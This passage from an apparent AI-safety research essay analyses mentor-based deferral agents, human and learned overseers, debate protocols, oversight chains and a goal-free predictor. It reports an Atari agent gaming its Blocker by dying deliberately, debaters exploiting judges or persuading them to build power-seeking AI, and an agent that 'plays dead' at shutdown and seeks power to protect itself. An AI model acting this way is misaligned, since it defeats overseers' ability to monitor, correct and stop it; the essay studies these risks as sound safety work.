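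*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) tested a different kind of agent that asks for help. The agents played CoinRun, a video game in which agents are prone to learn a goal that matches the real one only during training. For example, an agent that has always found the coin at the end of the level may learn to run to the end and ignore the coin. The study compared several rules for when to ask and found that asking consistently improved performance. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2024) summarised the answer to whether asking helps as "mostly yes", but added that current methods have substantial weaknesses. The result supports asking when a situation is unfamiliar, but it doesn't help with choosing β or L, because these agents don't use those parameters.

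### Whether deferral fades if novelty doesn't

The theorems imply that deferral becomes rare whatever the agent does. This includes a highly capable agent that keeps rebuilding its plant, with new reactors, catalysts and products every year, even though such an agent would seem to have to keep asking for help.

Golden Handcuffs can limit deferrals because a single history can contain only a limited amount of the kind of novelty that forces one. Suppose someone writes a program by flipping coins and lets it read the plant's record. Each moment has some probability of being where the program stops. The program can stop only once, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, however long the record gets. A moment forces a deferral if its probability is above a cut-off that shrinks in proportion to 1/L. Fewer than L moments can be above the cut-off, even if the plant never looks the same twice.

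Deferral can therefore fade while new situations keep arriving, because the later ones no longer count as new enough. The first time the reactor passes 200 degrees will always count if L is large, since a short program can identify it. But there are a limited number of short programs, so these simple firsts eventually run out. The first batch made with a new catalyst in the fourth reactor after the second redesign of the cooling system may require a program that is too long to force a deferral. An engineer would probably want to be asked about that batch too. If so, deferrals fall partly because of a gap in the protection.

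Plaut and colleagues make rare deferral possible in another way, by letting the agent transfer what it learns between similar states. *Avoiding Catastrophe* showed that rare deferral and safety can't be combined in general, so the agent needs some structure of this kind. Suppose the state consists of three readings, each between 0 and 1, and the agent needs one deferral in every cube with sides of 0.01. It could stop asking after a million deferrals, which would cover every cube. If its own projects widen the range of each reading tenfold, the total rises to a billion. Deferral therefore stays rare only while the agent mostly remains in regions it has already covered. If it opened up new ones at a steady rate, it would have to keep deferring at a steady rate too, or use a looser standard of similarity and accept more risk from each mistake.

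## Whether a mentor can act safely in situations only the agent understands

An engineer acting as the mentor may be able to run a plant safely without following the agent's plans for it, because a mentor needs to know only one safe action, whereas an overseer has to recognise every dangerous one. Cohen and Hutter rely on this, as do Ebtekar and Cohen.

The difference can be very large. Suppose there are 20 valves to choose from at each step of the twelve-step sequence that ruptures a pipe. An engineer who knew nothing about the danger and moved valves at random would have about a 1 in 4 × 10^15 chance of performing the sequence in twelve moves. But if the agent proposed the sequence, the engineer would have no reason to refuse.

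An agent that maximises reward makes the overseer's job even harder, because it searches for the plans that earn the most reward, and these may include plans whose danger the overseer misses. If the overseer wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a thousand, and dangerous plans earn high reward, the agent may keep proposing them until one is approved. A mentor's blind spots matter less, as long as nothing steers the mentor towards them.

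### Human overseers in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human overseers on three Atari games and chose a "catastrophe" for each: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers. The overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer blocked it, substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. The Blocker replaced the human while the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

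Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed badly. In that game, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by struggling with the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, which was to go to the top right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The researchers presume that the Blocker failed to stop this because the position looked different from the rest of the game. They checked its 20,000 training frames, spent 20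 minutes correcting mistaken labels, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20.

A person watching all 16 million frames might have noticed the new trick. But the overseer took an average of 0.8 seconds per observation in Pong, and at that rate watching every frame would take almost five months without a break.

The experiment also shows that acting safely can be easy. In Pong, the substitute action was always "up", so a mentor who knew only that could avoid the catastrophe without recognising the danger, whereas the Blocker's training set needed 120 examples of catastrophic actions. But such a mentor helps only if the agent hands over control in time, so part of the task of recognising danger moves from the human to the agent's test for unfamiliar situations. Saunders and colleagues point out that an algorithm for deciding when to request oversight must never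 miss a new kind of catastrophe.

### Taking over halfway through

The odds of 1 in 4 × 10^15 apply only if the engineer starts from the beginning. If the agent has already made eleven of the twelve movements, an engineer who picks the next valve at random has a 1 in 20 chance of rupturing the pipe. If the last movement is something engineers routinely do when they take control, such as opening a drain, the rupture is almost certain.

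Plaut and colleagues give the example of a doctor who supervises AI surgeons and steps in when situations are tricky. If the AI has been using a technique the doctor never learned, the doctor takes over a half-finished operation that may be dangerous either to continue or to stop.

The precedent theorems help in the valve example. "Eleven of the twelve movements are complete" is also an event, and a program to recognise it is about as long as one that recognises the full sequence. If the designers have set β or L high enough to cover both events, the agent probably won't be the first to cause either (with Golden Handcuffs, it certainly won't). But not every dangerous situation is an unfinished version of a simple event. Some might consist of hundreds of slightly unusual settings, each harmless on its own, whose combination only a very long program could recognise.

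Mentors can also lead the agent into danger without meaning to. Suppose engineers who take control usually move the reactor's temperature a degree up or down from its current level, and the agent earns slightly more at higher temperatures. One day, an engineer sets a new record of 181 degrees. After enough precedents, the agent can run the plant at 181, and the next engineer starts from there. The temperature could creep past 200 degrees this way, with a mentor setting every record, and neither theorem would be violated. Without the agent, the engineers would have lowered the temperature as often as they raised it. The coin-flip agent got past its own limit in much the same way.

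These agents defer when a situation is new to them, so the mentor also tends to take over at the worst moments. An engineer's record in ordinary operation is therefore weak evidence of how safe these handovers are.

Ebtekar and Cohen contrast their agent with methods that learn how often the machine and the human expert succeed, and compare the two to decide when to defer. Their safety trigger instead hands control to the mentor because the situation is new, even if the mentor understands it less well than the agent does. One argument for this design is that nobody can measure success rates in situations that have never occurred.

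Robotics researchers also have to deal with states that the learner has produced. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called DAgger, in which an expert says what to do in the states the learner has reached. This helps only if the expert still knows. Another method, RLIF, penalizes the learner when a person starts to intervene and doesn't require the person's corrections to be near-optimal. It therefore relies more on people noticing problems than on their fixing them. The case for mentors relies on nearly the opposite, and which ability is more reliable probably depends on the task.

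### Where the theorems rely on the mentor

The precedent theorems rule out a catastrophe entirely only if the mentor never causes it. A related result by Cohen and Hutter seems not to need a trusted mentor, but it may rule out very little in situations the mentor doesn't understand. They show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly never does anything its mentor would never do. However, a mentor's policy assigns probabilities to actions after every possible history, including histories no human has encountered. In a plant that the agent has transformed, the mentor might do anything a confused engineer might do, and the result doesn't rule out those actions.

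In Golden Handcuffs, every mentor must be safe, because any of them may get control when the safety trigger fires. The trigger normally hands over control for only one step, after which the optimising policy may resume control or a different mentor may take over. Suppose one engineer would handle a pressure surge by shutting the feed and then venting the reactor, while another would flood it with coolant and keep the vent closed. Each response might be safe if completed, but flooding the reactor and then venting it might not be.

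Designers could avoid this particular problem by choosing one mentor for emergencies and leaving that mentor in control for longer. Ebtekar and Cohen expect minor variants of their algorithm to behave similarly. The mentor would still have to deal with whatever the optimising policy had done before the handover.

Kosoy's theorem avoids the difficulty by assuming that the mentor never lowers the best long-run value in any state, however the agent got there. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, each input can depend on the agent's earlier actions, and the theorem compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs. If the agent creates conditions the mentor doesn't understand, the agent is therefore held to a lower standard. Plaut and colleagues want a mentor who is almost always safe, but the mentor has to be safe on the inputs that arise when the agent is in control, and nobody can check that by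 watching the mentor work alone.

Their sequel, *Safe Learning*, largely avoids this problem. It compares the agent with a mentor who runs the plant alone from the start. For example:

- The mentor, working alone, would earn an average reward of 0.9 per step.
- The agent has taken the plant into a condition where the mentor would earn only 0.5.
- The agent earns 0.6 there.

On the same inputs, the agent beats the mentor by 0.1. Compared with the mentor's own run, it falls short by 0.3, because it loses 0.4 by being in worse states and recovers 0.1 by acting better in them. The 0.4 is how much worse off the mentor would be if it were put in the agent's situation. The theorem shows that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor's own run can't stay above zero as the run gets longer.

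This is the best formal answer to the objection in these papers, because the mentor only has to do well in situations the mentor would have reached alone. That is enough because the agent learns to predict the mentor and mostly stays in states like those the mentor would visit. But the objection is about agents that use their superior understanding to go somewhere else, and such an agent would lose this protection.

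### A mentor who is safe 999 times in 1,000

The product-of-payoffs model, in which each payoff is the chance of getting through one step without a catastrophe, shows how much a slightly unreliable mentor costs. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe in familiar conditions but has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe on each unfamiliar step. Over 1,000 unfamiliar steps, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe is

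0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

An agent with zero regret is exactly as safe as its mentor, so it also has only a 37 per cent chance of never causing a catastrophe. The calculation doesn't require the mentor's mistakes to be independent, because each payoff is already conditional on no earlier catastrophe.

For a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 unfamiliar steps, the mentor would need a 0.99999 chance of avoiding it on each step. Over 100,000 unfamiliar steps, the required chance per step rises to 0.9999999. Confirming that a person was this reliable would take an enormous number of trials, each in a situation unfamiliar to them.

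Even if the agent rarely defers, a small risk of catastrophe at each deferral can add up. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, the bound on the total number of deferrals grows with the number of steps, T. With one input, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on deferrals caused by unfamiliar inputs grows as T^(2/3), which gives 10,000 deferrals in a million steps and 1 million in a billion steps. If the mentor had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each deferral, the total risk from these deferrals would be about 1 per cent over a million steps and 63 per cent over a billion. The agent may defer less often than the bound allows, so the real risk could be lower.

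Plaut and colleagues point out that even if the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe, their regret bound can still show how quickly the agent becomes unsafe. That could be useful for a plant planned to run for 20 years.

The 37 per cent figure is too pessimistic for a mentor who learns. If the risk were 0.001 on the first unfamiliar step, half that on the second, a third of it on the third and so on, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps would be 99.3 per cent. The mentor in *Avoiding Catastrophe* can't learn, because its policy is fixed and depends only on the current input. The Bayesian papers allow learning, since their mentors' policies depend on the whole history. But a mentor can learn only from mistakes that are discovered, ideally before the next handover.

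### Harm that appears later

Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that the overseer could avert at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. They contrast these with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the loss and it is often too late to save the point. A mentor who takes over after such a mistake may have no safe action left, although the case for mentors assumes that at least one remains.

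Cohen and Hutter correctly note that their theorem holds even for catastrophes that people can't recognise immediately, but the protection depends on which event the designers manage to cover. Suppose the agent varies the pump speeds in a complicated pattern that slowly weakens a pipe, and the pipe bursts a week later. The designers have covered only the simple event "the pressure reading has dropped to zero". Once the reading is zero, every available action completes that event, so every plan has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent defers. The mentor then takes the action that officially completes the event.

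The theorem holds in this case, because the agent wasn't in control when the event first happened. But even a perfect mentor can cause the event, which violates the further assumption that the mentor never does. The same thing can happen with Golden Handcuffs, because its safety trigger also fires once the reading drops to zero.

The agent has little reason to prevent the burst, either. At a discount factor of 0.99, a loss a week away counts for about 10^(−44) of its full size, which is too small to affect most decisions even if L is 10^30.

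To prevent the burst, the designers need to cover the event "the latest action makes a burst likely within a week". The agent then won't be the first to take such an action. But recognising that event takes a much longer program, so L or β has to be more extreme. The mentor must also avoid the event without being able to recognise it. An engineer starting from scratch would probably avoid it, since the pattern is complicated. But an engineer who takes over halfway through and leaves the pumps alone out of caution might complete the pattern.

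### Speed and practice

The theorems assume that the mentor can choose an action as soon as the agent defers, however long and strange the history is. If an agent chooses a setting every minute, a 30-day history contains 43,200 actions. An engineer who spent 0.8 seconds on each would need more than nine and a half hours just to look through them.

Saunders and colleagues expect people to take at least 0.1 seconds per observation, so human intervention is unsuitable for inherently fast tasks. Slowing down a computer task may make the agent learn too slowly to be useful. They also suggest that in some environments an algorithm could hold back any action that might lead somewhere new until a person has time to judge it, though this works only where actions can be delayed.

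People overseeing a mature agent also get very little practice. At first, the Pong agent proposed a catastrophic action about once in every 166 observations. After it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, so a person would watch for roughly 22 hours between attempts. The researchers estimate that collecting the Blocker's 120 examples at the lower rate would have taken 110 days instead of four hours. They estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents explore much more slowly.

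The overseer's replacement still had to keep monitoring the agents for them to be safe. When the researchers penalized agents heavily for catastrophes but didn't block catastrophic actions, the agents never stopped taking them. After an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between 10^(−9) and 0.3. It stopped attempting such actions only when the researchers switched off learning and made it always take its preferred action. They concluded that the network was forgetting situations it no longer encountered.

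The agents in the experiment were small networks playing simple games in 2017, and the overseers watched from the first frame, so they never had to take over midway through a plan they didn't understand. The experiment probably makes the mentor's job look easier than it would be with a superhuman agent. The theorems guarantee that deferral becomes rare, so an engineer may have had little recent practice when the plant is in its least familiar condition.

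According to *UniIntervene++*, systems that combine robot learning with human intervention still generally rely on a person to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and correct it. *UniIntervene++* gives the last two jobs to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a backup. That could save a lot of labour, but the person would mostly be left with cases that the second agent had handled badly.

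### A fallback that always works

Many of these difficulties would disappear if the mentor had one procedure that was safe to use in any condition, as moving up was in Pong. An emergency shutdown is the obvious candidate. To use it, the engineer wouldn't need to understand the agent's plan, read its history or match its skill.

Doing nothing isn't enough for a reactor that needs constant cooling, and actively shutting it down requires things such as a full tank of backup coolant. If the agent had used some of that coolant because doing so served its goals, the engineer could follow the procedure perfectly and still fail to save the reactor. The mentor's competence therefore depends partly on the agent leaving the plant in a condition where the procedure works.

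The precedent theorems may be more useful for protecting the fallback than for preventing the catastrophe. A very short program can check whether the tank is less than half full, so covering that event requires much less caution than covering a complicated explosion. Designers who thought of the tank could forbid the agent to use it. The theorems would add protection for requirements that nobody had listed, as long as a short program could check them and no mentor had already set a precedent for violating them, for example by emptying the tank in a drill.

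The fallback also has to cover everything the agent has started. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that their agent might create a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who overrides the original may be unable to stop it. For example, an engineer could shut down the reactor and the agent that ran it while the successor kept running on a supplier's computers.

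## Whether a more capable mentor can be built

The theorems treat a mentor as a policy, so the mentor could be a computer program or an engineer with AI advisers instead of an unaided person. A more capable mentor could make handovers less dangerous and set more precedents for the agent to follow, but designers would need reasons to trust it.

### AI mentors and formal proof

An AI mentor, which Ebtekar and Cohen allow for, could read a month of plant records in seconds, and it wouldn't get out of practice between handovers. The long wait before the agent can act alone would also matter less if a capable AI ran the plant in the meantime.

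Using a program as the mentor makes it easier to apply the guarantee that the agent never takes an action all its mentors would rule out. The L required depends on the length of a program that computes what the mentors would do, and for an AI mentor such a program already exists. But the program must also be short, because each extra bit doubles L, and a neural network with a billion 8-bit parameters can take 8 billion bits to write out. Most networks also give every possible action some small probability, so they never rule anything out completely.

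Adding mentors can make the agent more capable, but it weakens the safety guarantee, because the agent avoids only what all of them avoid. If each of ten mentors independently had a 1 per cent chance of ever causing an explosion, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10 per cent. Adding mentors also loosens the performance bound. One of its terms is inversely proportional to the square of the probability of picking a given mentor for a random handover, so that term is 100 times larger with ten equally likely mentors than with one.

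Designers could instead use a committee of ten AIs as the mentor, and have it take an action only if all ten approve. The committee would take a dangerous action only if all ten made the same mistake. But AIs trained on similar data may well share mistakes, and the committee would need a safe default for when its members disagreed.

Ebtekar and Cohen's proposed ground for trusting a more powerful mentor is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. For the plant, designers would have to write down:

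1. a definition of each bad event, precise enough for a computer to check;
2. a model of how the plant responds to the mentor's actions;
3. the range of conditions in which the mentor might have to take over.

They would then have to prove that, in the model, the mentor never causes a bad event from any of those conditions.

Defining the bad events may be the hardest part, because the mentor also has to avoid disasters nobody has described. Human engineers probably avoid most of these because they aren't searching for unusual plans. An AI mentor that searches for high rewards might find a twelve-step valve sequence that ruptures pipes, and the proof wouldn't rule this out unless somebody had listed ruptured pipes as a bad event.

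The model is also a problem, because the proof is only as reliable as the model. If designers had an accurate model of the whole plant, they could also use it to check the agent's plans and would have less need for a mentor.

A more modest mentor seems easier to verify. Suppose designers prove that a mentor program can shut down the reactor safely whenever the temperature, pressure and coolant level are within certain limits. As with the tank of backup coolant, a comparatively small L would stop the optimising policy from being the first to breach these limits. Accidents and human mentors could still take the plant outside those limits.

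The shutdown program can act, so it is a real mentor. But it doesn't make the agent more capable, because it sets no precedents for better production. To become more capable, the agent needs mentors that do new things, and those mentors are the hardest to verify.

### How debate lets a weaker judge decide

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides who won. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the hope is that true claims will be easier to defend than false ones.

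Suppose one AI says that, in a simulation, a 30-day production schedule never exceeds the pressure limit. The schedule contains 43,200 settings, too many for an engineer to check. The AI states what the simulation shows halfway through, and an opposing AI picks the half it thinks contains an error. They split that half in the same way. After 16 rounds, they are arguing about a single step, and the engineer has to check only that step.

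In theory, debate lets a weak judge, limited to polynomial time, settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes an impractically long time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that the judge needs to read very little of the debate, even for complex tasks.

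Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debater who claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. A quick test shows the opponent that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But finding out which one would mean finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The opponent has to guess which range to challenge, and will probably guess wrong. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

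Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution changes what the opponent has to do:

1. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The other AI, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the smaller claims.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is small enough for a person to judge. The prover earns more the further off the estimator's probabilities were, provided that it identified the direction of the error.

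If one of ten claims is false and neither AI knows which, the estimator can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that claim in the same way, the next error is about 1 point. The estimator therefore no longer has to find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold its own against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can win too, but only if its argument is stable. This means that if each smaller claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρ·ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. (An earlier version of the theorem contained an error, which they corrected by changing the definition of stability.)

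This condition is awkward for safety arguments, because one bad step can make a whole plan unsafe. When a claim depends on both halves, ρ is 2. Over the 16 rounds of the schedule example, the honest prover's guaranteed reward falls to 1/2^17, or about one in 131,000. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with the square of 131,000, which is about 17 billion. Checking all 43,200 settings would take far less computation.

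Redundancy helps. If a plant has three working safety interlocks and needs only one, then ρ is 1, because all three would have to fail together for the protection to fail. So it may be easier to show by debate that a plant has good backups than that a long plan contains no mistakes.

If the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. Rejection is safe when the protocol is deciding whether to approve a new plan, but not when a reactor is overheating and the protocol rejects every argument for every response.

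### What happens with real judges

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment on supervising more capable systems, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They found that people chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant alone or people without it. More recent experiments suggest that debate also helps people, but not enough to make them reliable.

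In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. People chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. The best result came from combining several people's answers by weighted voting, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent but still left about a third of the combined answers wrong.

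Debaters can also win people over with rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would similarly select for tricks that work.

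Debate has had mixed results with AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which is encouraging for safety, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

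Debate may be more useful for training AI systems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model increasingly learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent.

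In early runs, however, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long responses, which the judge tended to favour, so the researchers had to impose a limit of up to 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge unless designers restrict the debaters. They could measure this exploitation because they knew the answers to the mathematics problems, but nobody would know the right answers for a plant that only the agent understands.

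### Chains of overseers

If the gap between a person and a superhuman agent is too wide, designers could try to cross it in steps. A trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this would work by having language models play four games in which one side tries to evade or mislead the other. They measured capability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point advantage means winning about ten games out of eleven. These are their estimates of success for a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps:

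| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks beside the much lower figures for the rest. The chances are so low partly because every step has to succeed. Three steps with a 90 per cent chance each give 73 per cent overall.

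Encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges did better in the debate game, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Extra steps in a chain of oversight help most in games like this, where overseers gain more from added capability than their opponents do. The researchers estimated how chains would perform from trends in single games, without running a whole chain, and the models were deceptive only because they were prompted to be. The estimates are weak evidence about today's models, but they show that a chain isn't automatically safer than its individual steps.

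### Turning a judge into a mentor

A debate judge is an overseer rather than a mentor, but debate could also produce a mentor who can act. An engineer who has just taken control could ask two AIs what to do, listen to them argue, and carry out the winning suggestion.

Having the mentor follow AI advice would also give up the main advantage of a mentor, because safety would then depend on the mentor spotting bad plans, which is the overseer's job. An engineer who follows AI advice will carry out the twelve-step valve sequence if one AI recommends it and the other can't expose the danger.

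Debates also take time to read. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, each of the two debaters had three turns of up to 100 words. At 400 words a minute, a full-length debate would take a minute and a half to read, but the plant's agent acts once a minute. Designers would therefore probably use debate in advance to train an AI mentor, and they would still have to decide whether to trust the result.

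Cohen also objects that a debater wants to win and the judge can affect the world, so a debater could gain by persuading the judge to build another AI that seizes power, replaces the judge and declares that debater the winner. The opposing debater has a strong incentive to expose such a plan, but it has to do so before the first debater persuades the judge.

Warning the judge that the other debater is being manipulative may not help much. If judges always stopped reading after such a warning, a losing debater could make false accusations. Cohen suggested that a debater who asks the judge to stop reading should win only 25 per cent of the time, but a manipulative debater would then win 75 per cent of the time even when its opponent caught it. Debate therefore seems to need judges who are easier to warn than to manipulate, and nobody has shown that this is true of people when the debaters are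 superhuman.

### A predictor with no goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that doesn't try to achieve anything. One part would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if that probability was higher than people were willing to accept.

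In the reactor example, a theory with a weight of 4 per cent predicts a runaway reaction above 200 degrees. A predictor that used only the most probable theory would classify the hotter plan as safe. Scientist AI would use both theories, report a 4 per cent chance of disaster, and block the plan if the maximum allowed risk were lower than that.

Scientist AI is designed partly to prevent the kind of manipulation Cohen describes. Its training objective wouldn't depend on what people did with its answers, whereas a debater is rewarded when the judge believes it. Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking it only about hypothetical situations, to reduce the risk that it develops goals of its own. These are plausible reasons to trust it more than a debater, but the proposal is a research plan, with no theorem comparable to those for mentors.

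People would have to define harm, and Bengio and colleagues themselves say that it seems impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong. People would also have to set a very low tolerance for the risk of harm from each action. An agent that acts once a minute takes 525,600 actions a year. If each action carried a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 41 per cent.

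Unprecedented events pose the same problem here as they do for Golden Handcuffs. If the predictor used the same kind of prior, its estimate of the risk from a new event E would be at least about 2^(−K(E)−C), where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event. With a tolerance of one in a million, the guardrail would be guaranteed to block an event only if K(E) + C is below about 20 bits. A lower tolerance would cover more disasters but also block more harmless new events, as a higher L does.

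The guardrail can also stop the agent from opening a vent, but it can't decide what to do instead if the pressure is rising. Designers could have the predictor rate every available plan and have the system carry out the one rated safest. But that plan may be one whose danger the predictor has missed. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful plans, and the predictor has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of rating each one completely safe. The chance that it rates at least one of them completely safe is then 63 per cent. A system that kept carrying out its top-rated plan would also be an agent, which is what Bengio and colleagues want to avoid.

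It seems better for the engineer to propose an action and the predictor to check it. The engineer doesn't search through thousands of plans, so a harmful one has far fewer chances to pass the check. The predictor might also detect that opening a drain would complete the twelve-step sequence, which the engineer couldn't know after taking over halfway through.

### Where the trust comes from

Each of these proposals strengthens the mentor by relying on something else that must also be trustworthy. A verified mentor depends on the people who defined the bad events and modelled the plant. A chain of overseers depends on the first AI in the chain, which people have to trust on other grounds. The last round of prover-estimator debate uses human judgement, which the theorem assumes is correct. Scientist AI depends on its training and on people's definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues expect that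 a person or another AI could question it about its reasons, but this requires a judge who can recognise a bad answer.

So the argument ends with a human, but that doesn't necessarily defeat it. Checking one step of a simulation is much easier than running the plant, and an engineer who could do neither the agent's job nor the mentor's might still check that step well. The argument depends on each stage making the human's task easier without adding too much risk of its own. If ten stages each worked 99 per cent of the time and failed independently, all ten would work together only about 90 per cent of the time.

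A stronger mentor would also be of limited use. If designers could build a trusted AI as capable as the agent, they could let it run the plant instead. If the trusted AI were less capable, the agent could still create situations that the trusted AI doesn't understand. An AI mentor would be most useful if it were as capable as the agent but too slow or expensive to use all the time, and therefore took over only when needed. But a slow mentor might not respond to an emergency in time.

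## Whether the agent can gain by influencing its mentor

However capable the mentor is, the agent may be able to influence them. It could mislead the engineer who takes over, avoid situations in which it has to hand over, talk the manager into entering higher scores, or gradually get everyone used to running the reactor hotter. These are influences on four different things:

- what the mentor does when the agent defers;
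- when the agent defers;
- what reward the operator enters;
- what the mentor comes to treat as normal.

An agent has an incentive to influence its mentor only if doing so raises the quantity it maximises. The agent's definition specifies this quantity exactly. Without such an incentive, the agent could still influence the mentor by accident.

### What the mentor does

At each step, the Golden Handcuffs optimising policy looks for the policy π with the highest expected value V(π, h) from the current history h, averaged over its world-models. V(π, h) is the value of following π forever, so the mentor doesn't appear in the calculation. As Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge, the agent usually optimises as if it would never yield to a mentor. The pessimistic agent plans in the same way, using its hypotheses about the mentor's policy only to decide whether to defer.

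The optimising policy expects to gain nothing by influencing its mentor, the engineer, because its plan assumes the engineer never controls the plant. An agent that took the handovers into account could have a large incentive to influence the engineer. At a discount factor of 0.99, the engineer still runs the plant about 73 per cent of the time after a year. If the engineer's settings earn 0.6 on average and the agent could persuade the engineer to use settings that earn 0.8, it would expect to gain about 0.73 × 0.2, or 0.15.

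The agent also has no reason to help the engineer. If it is halfway through a delicate procedure, it plans as though it will finish the job itself, so it gains nothing by leaving the engineer a note.

The agent can still gain by influencing what the engineer does outside the mentor role. Suppose the plant has a hand-operated valve that the agent can't turn, and opening it would raise the yield. Persuading the engineer to open it raises V, because the engineer is then part of the environment, like a pump. The formula leaves out only the choices the engineer makes as mentor.

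### When the mentor takes over

The optimising policy expects to lose nothing by handing over, so it gains nothing by preventing handovers. For example, suppose L is 99 and the agent sees a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would bring a reward of −99 forever. Otherwise it expects 0.9, so its value is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 99, or about −0.1, and it stays in control. A free inspection would reveal whether the fault exists, but the agent could not repair it. If the inspection finds the fault, the value drops to −99 and a mentor takes over. If not, the value rises to 0.9. The expected value is still about −0.1, so the agent is indifferent to the inspection, whereas an agent that wanted to stay in control would have a reason to skip it.

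The agent tends to avoid the safety trigger because it avoids situations where it expects low rewards. This is harmless as long as its expectations are reasonable.

Indifference of this kind can break down when other people react to a handover. Ebtekar and Cohen give the example of an agent with a shutdown button:

1. The designers program the agent to act only while nobody has pressed the button, and to plan as if nobody ever will.
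2. In the agent's plans the button does nothing, so it has no direct reason to spend resources on it.
3. The agent then learns that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap an agent that kept going.
4. It concludes that if someone pressed the button, it should "play dead".
5. Playing dead would leave it open to lower rewards, so it may try to persuade people or gain power to protect itself.

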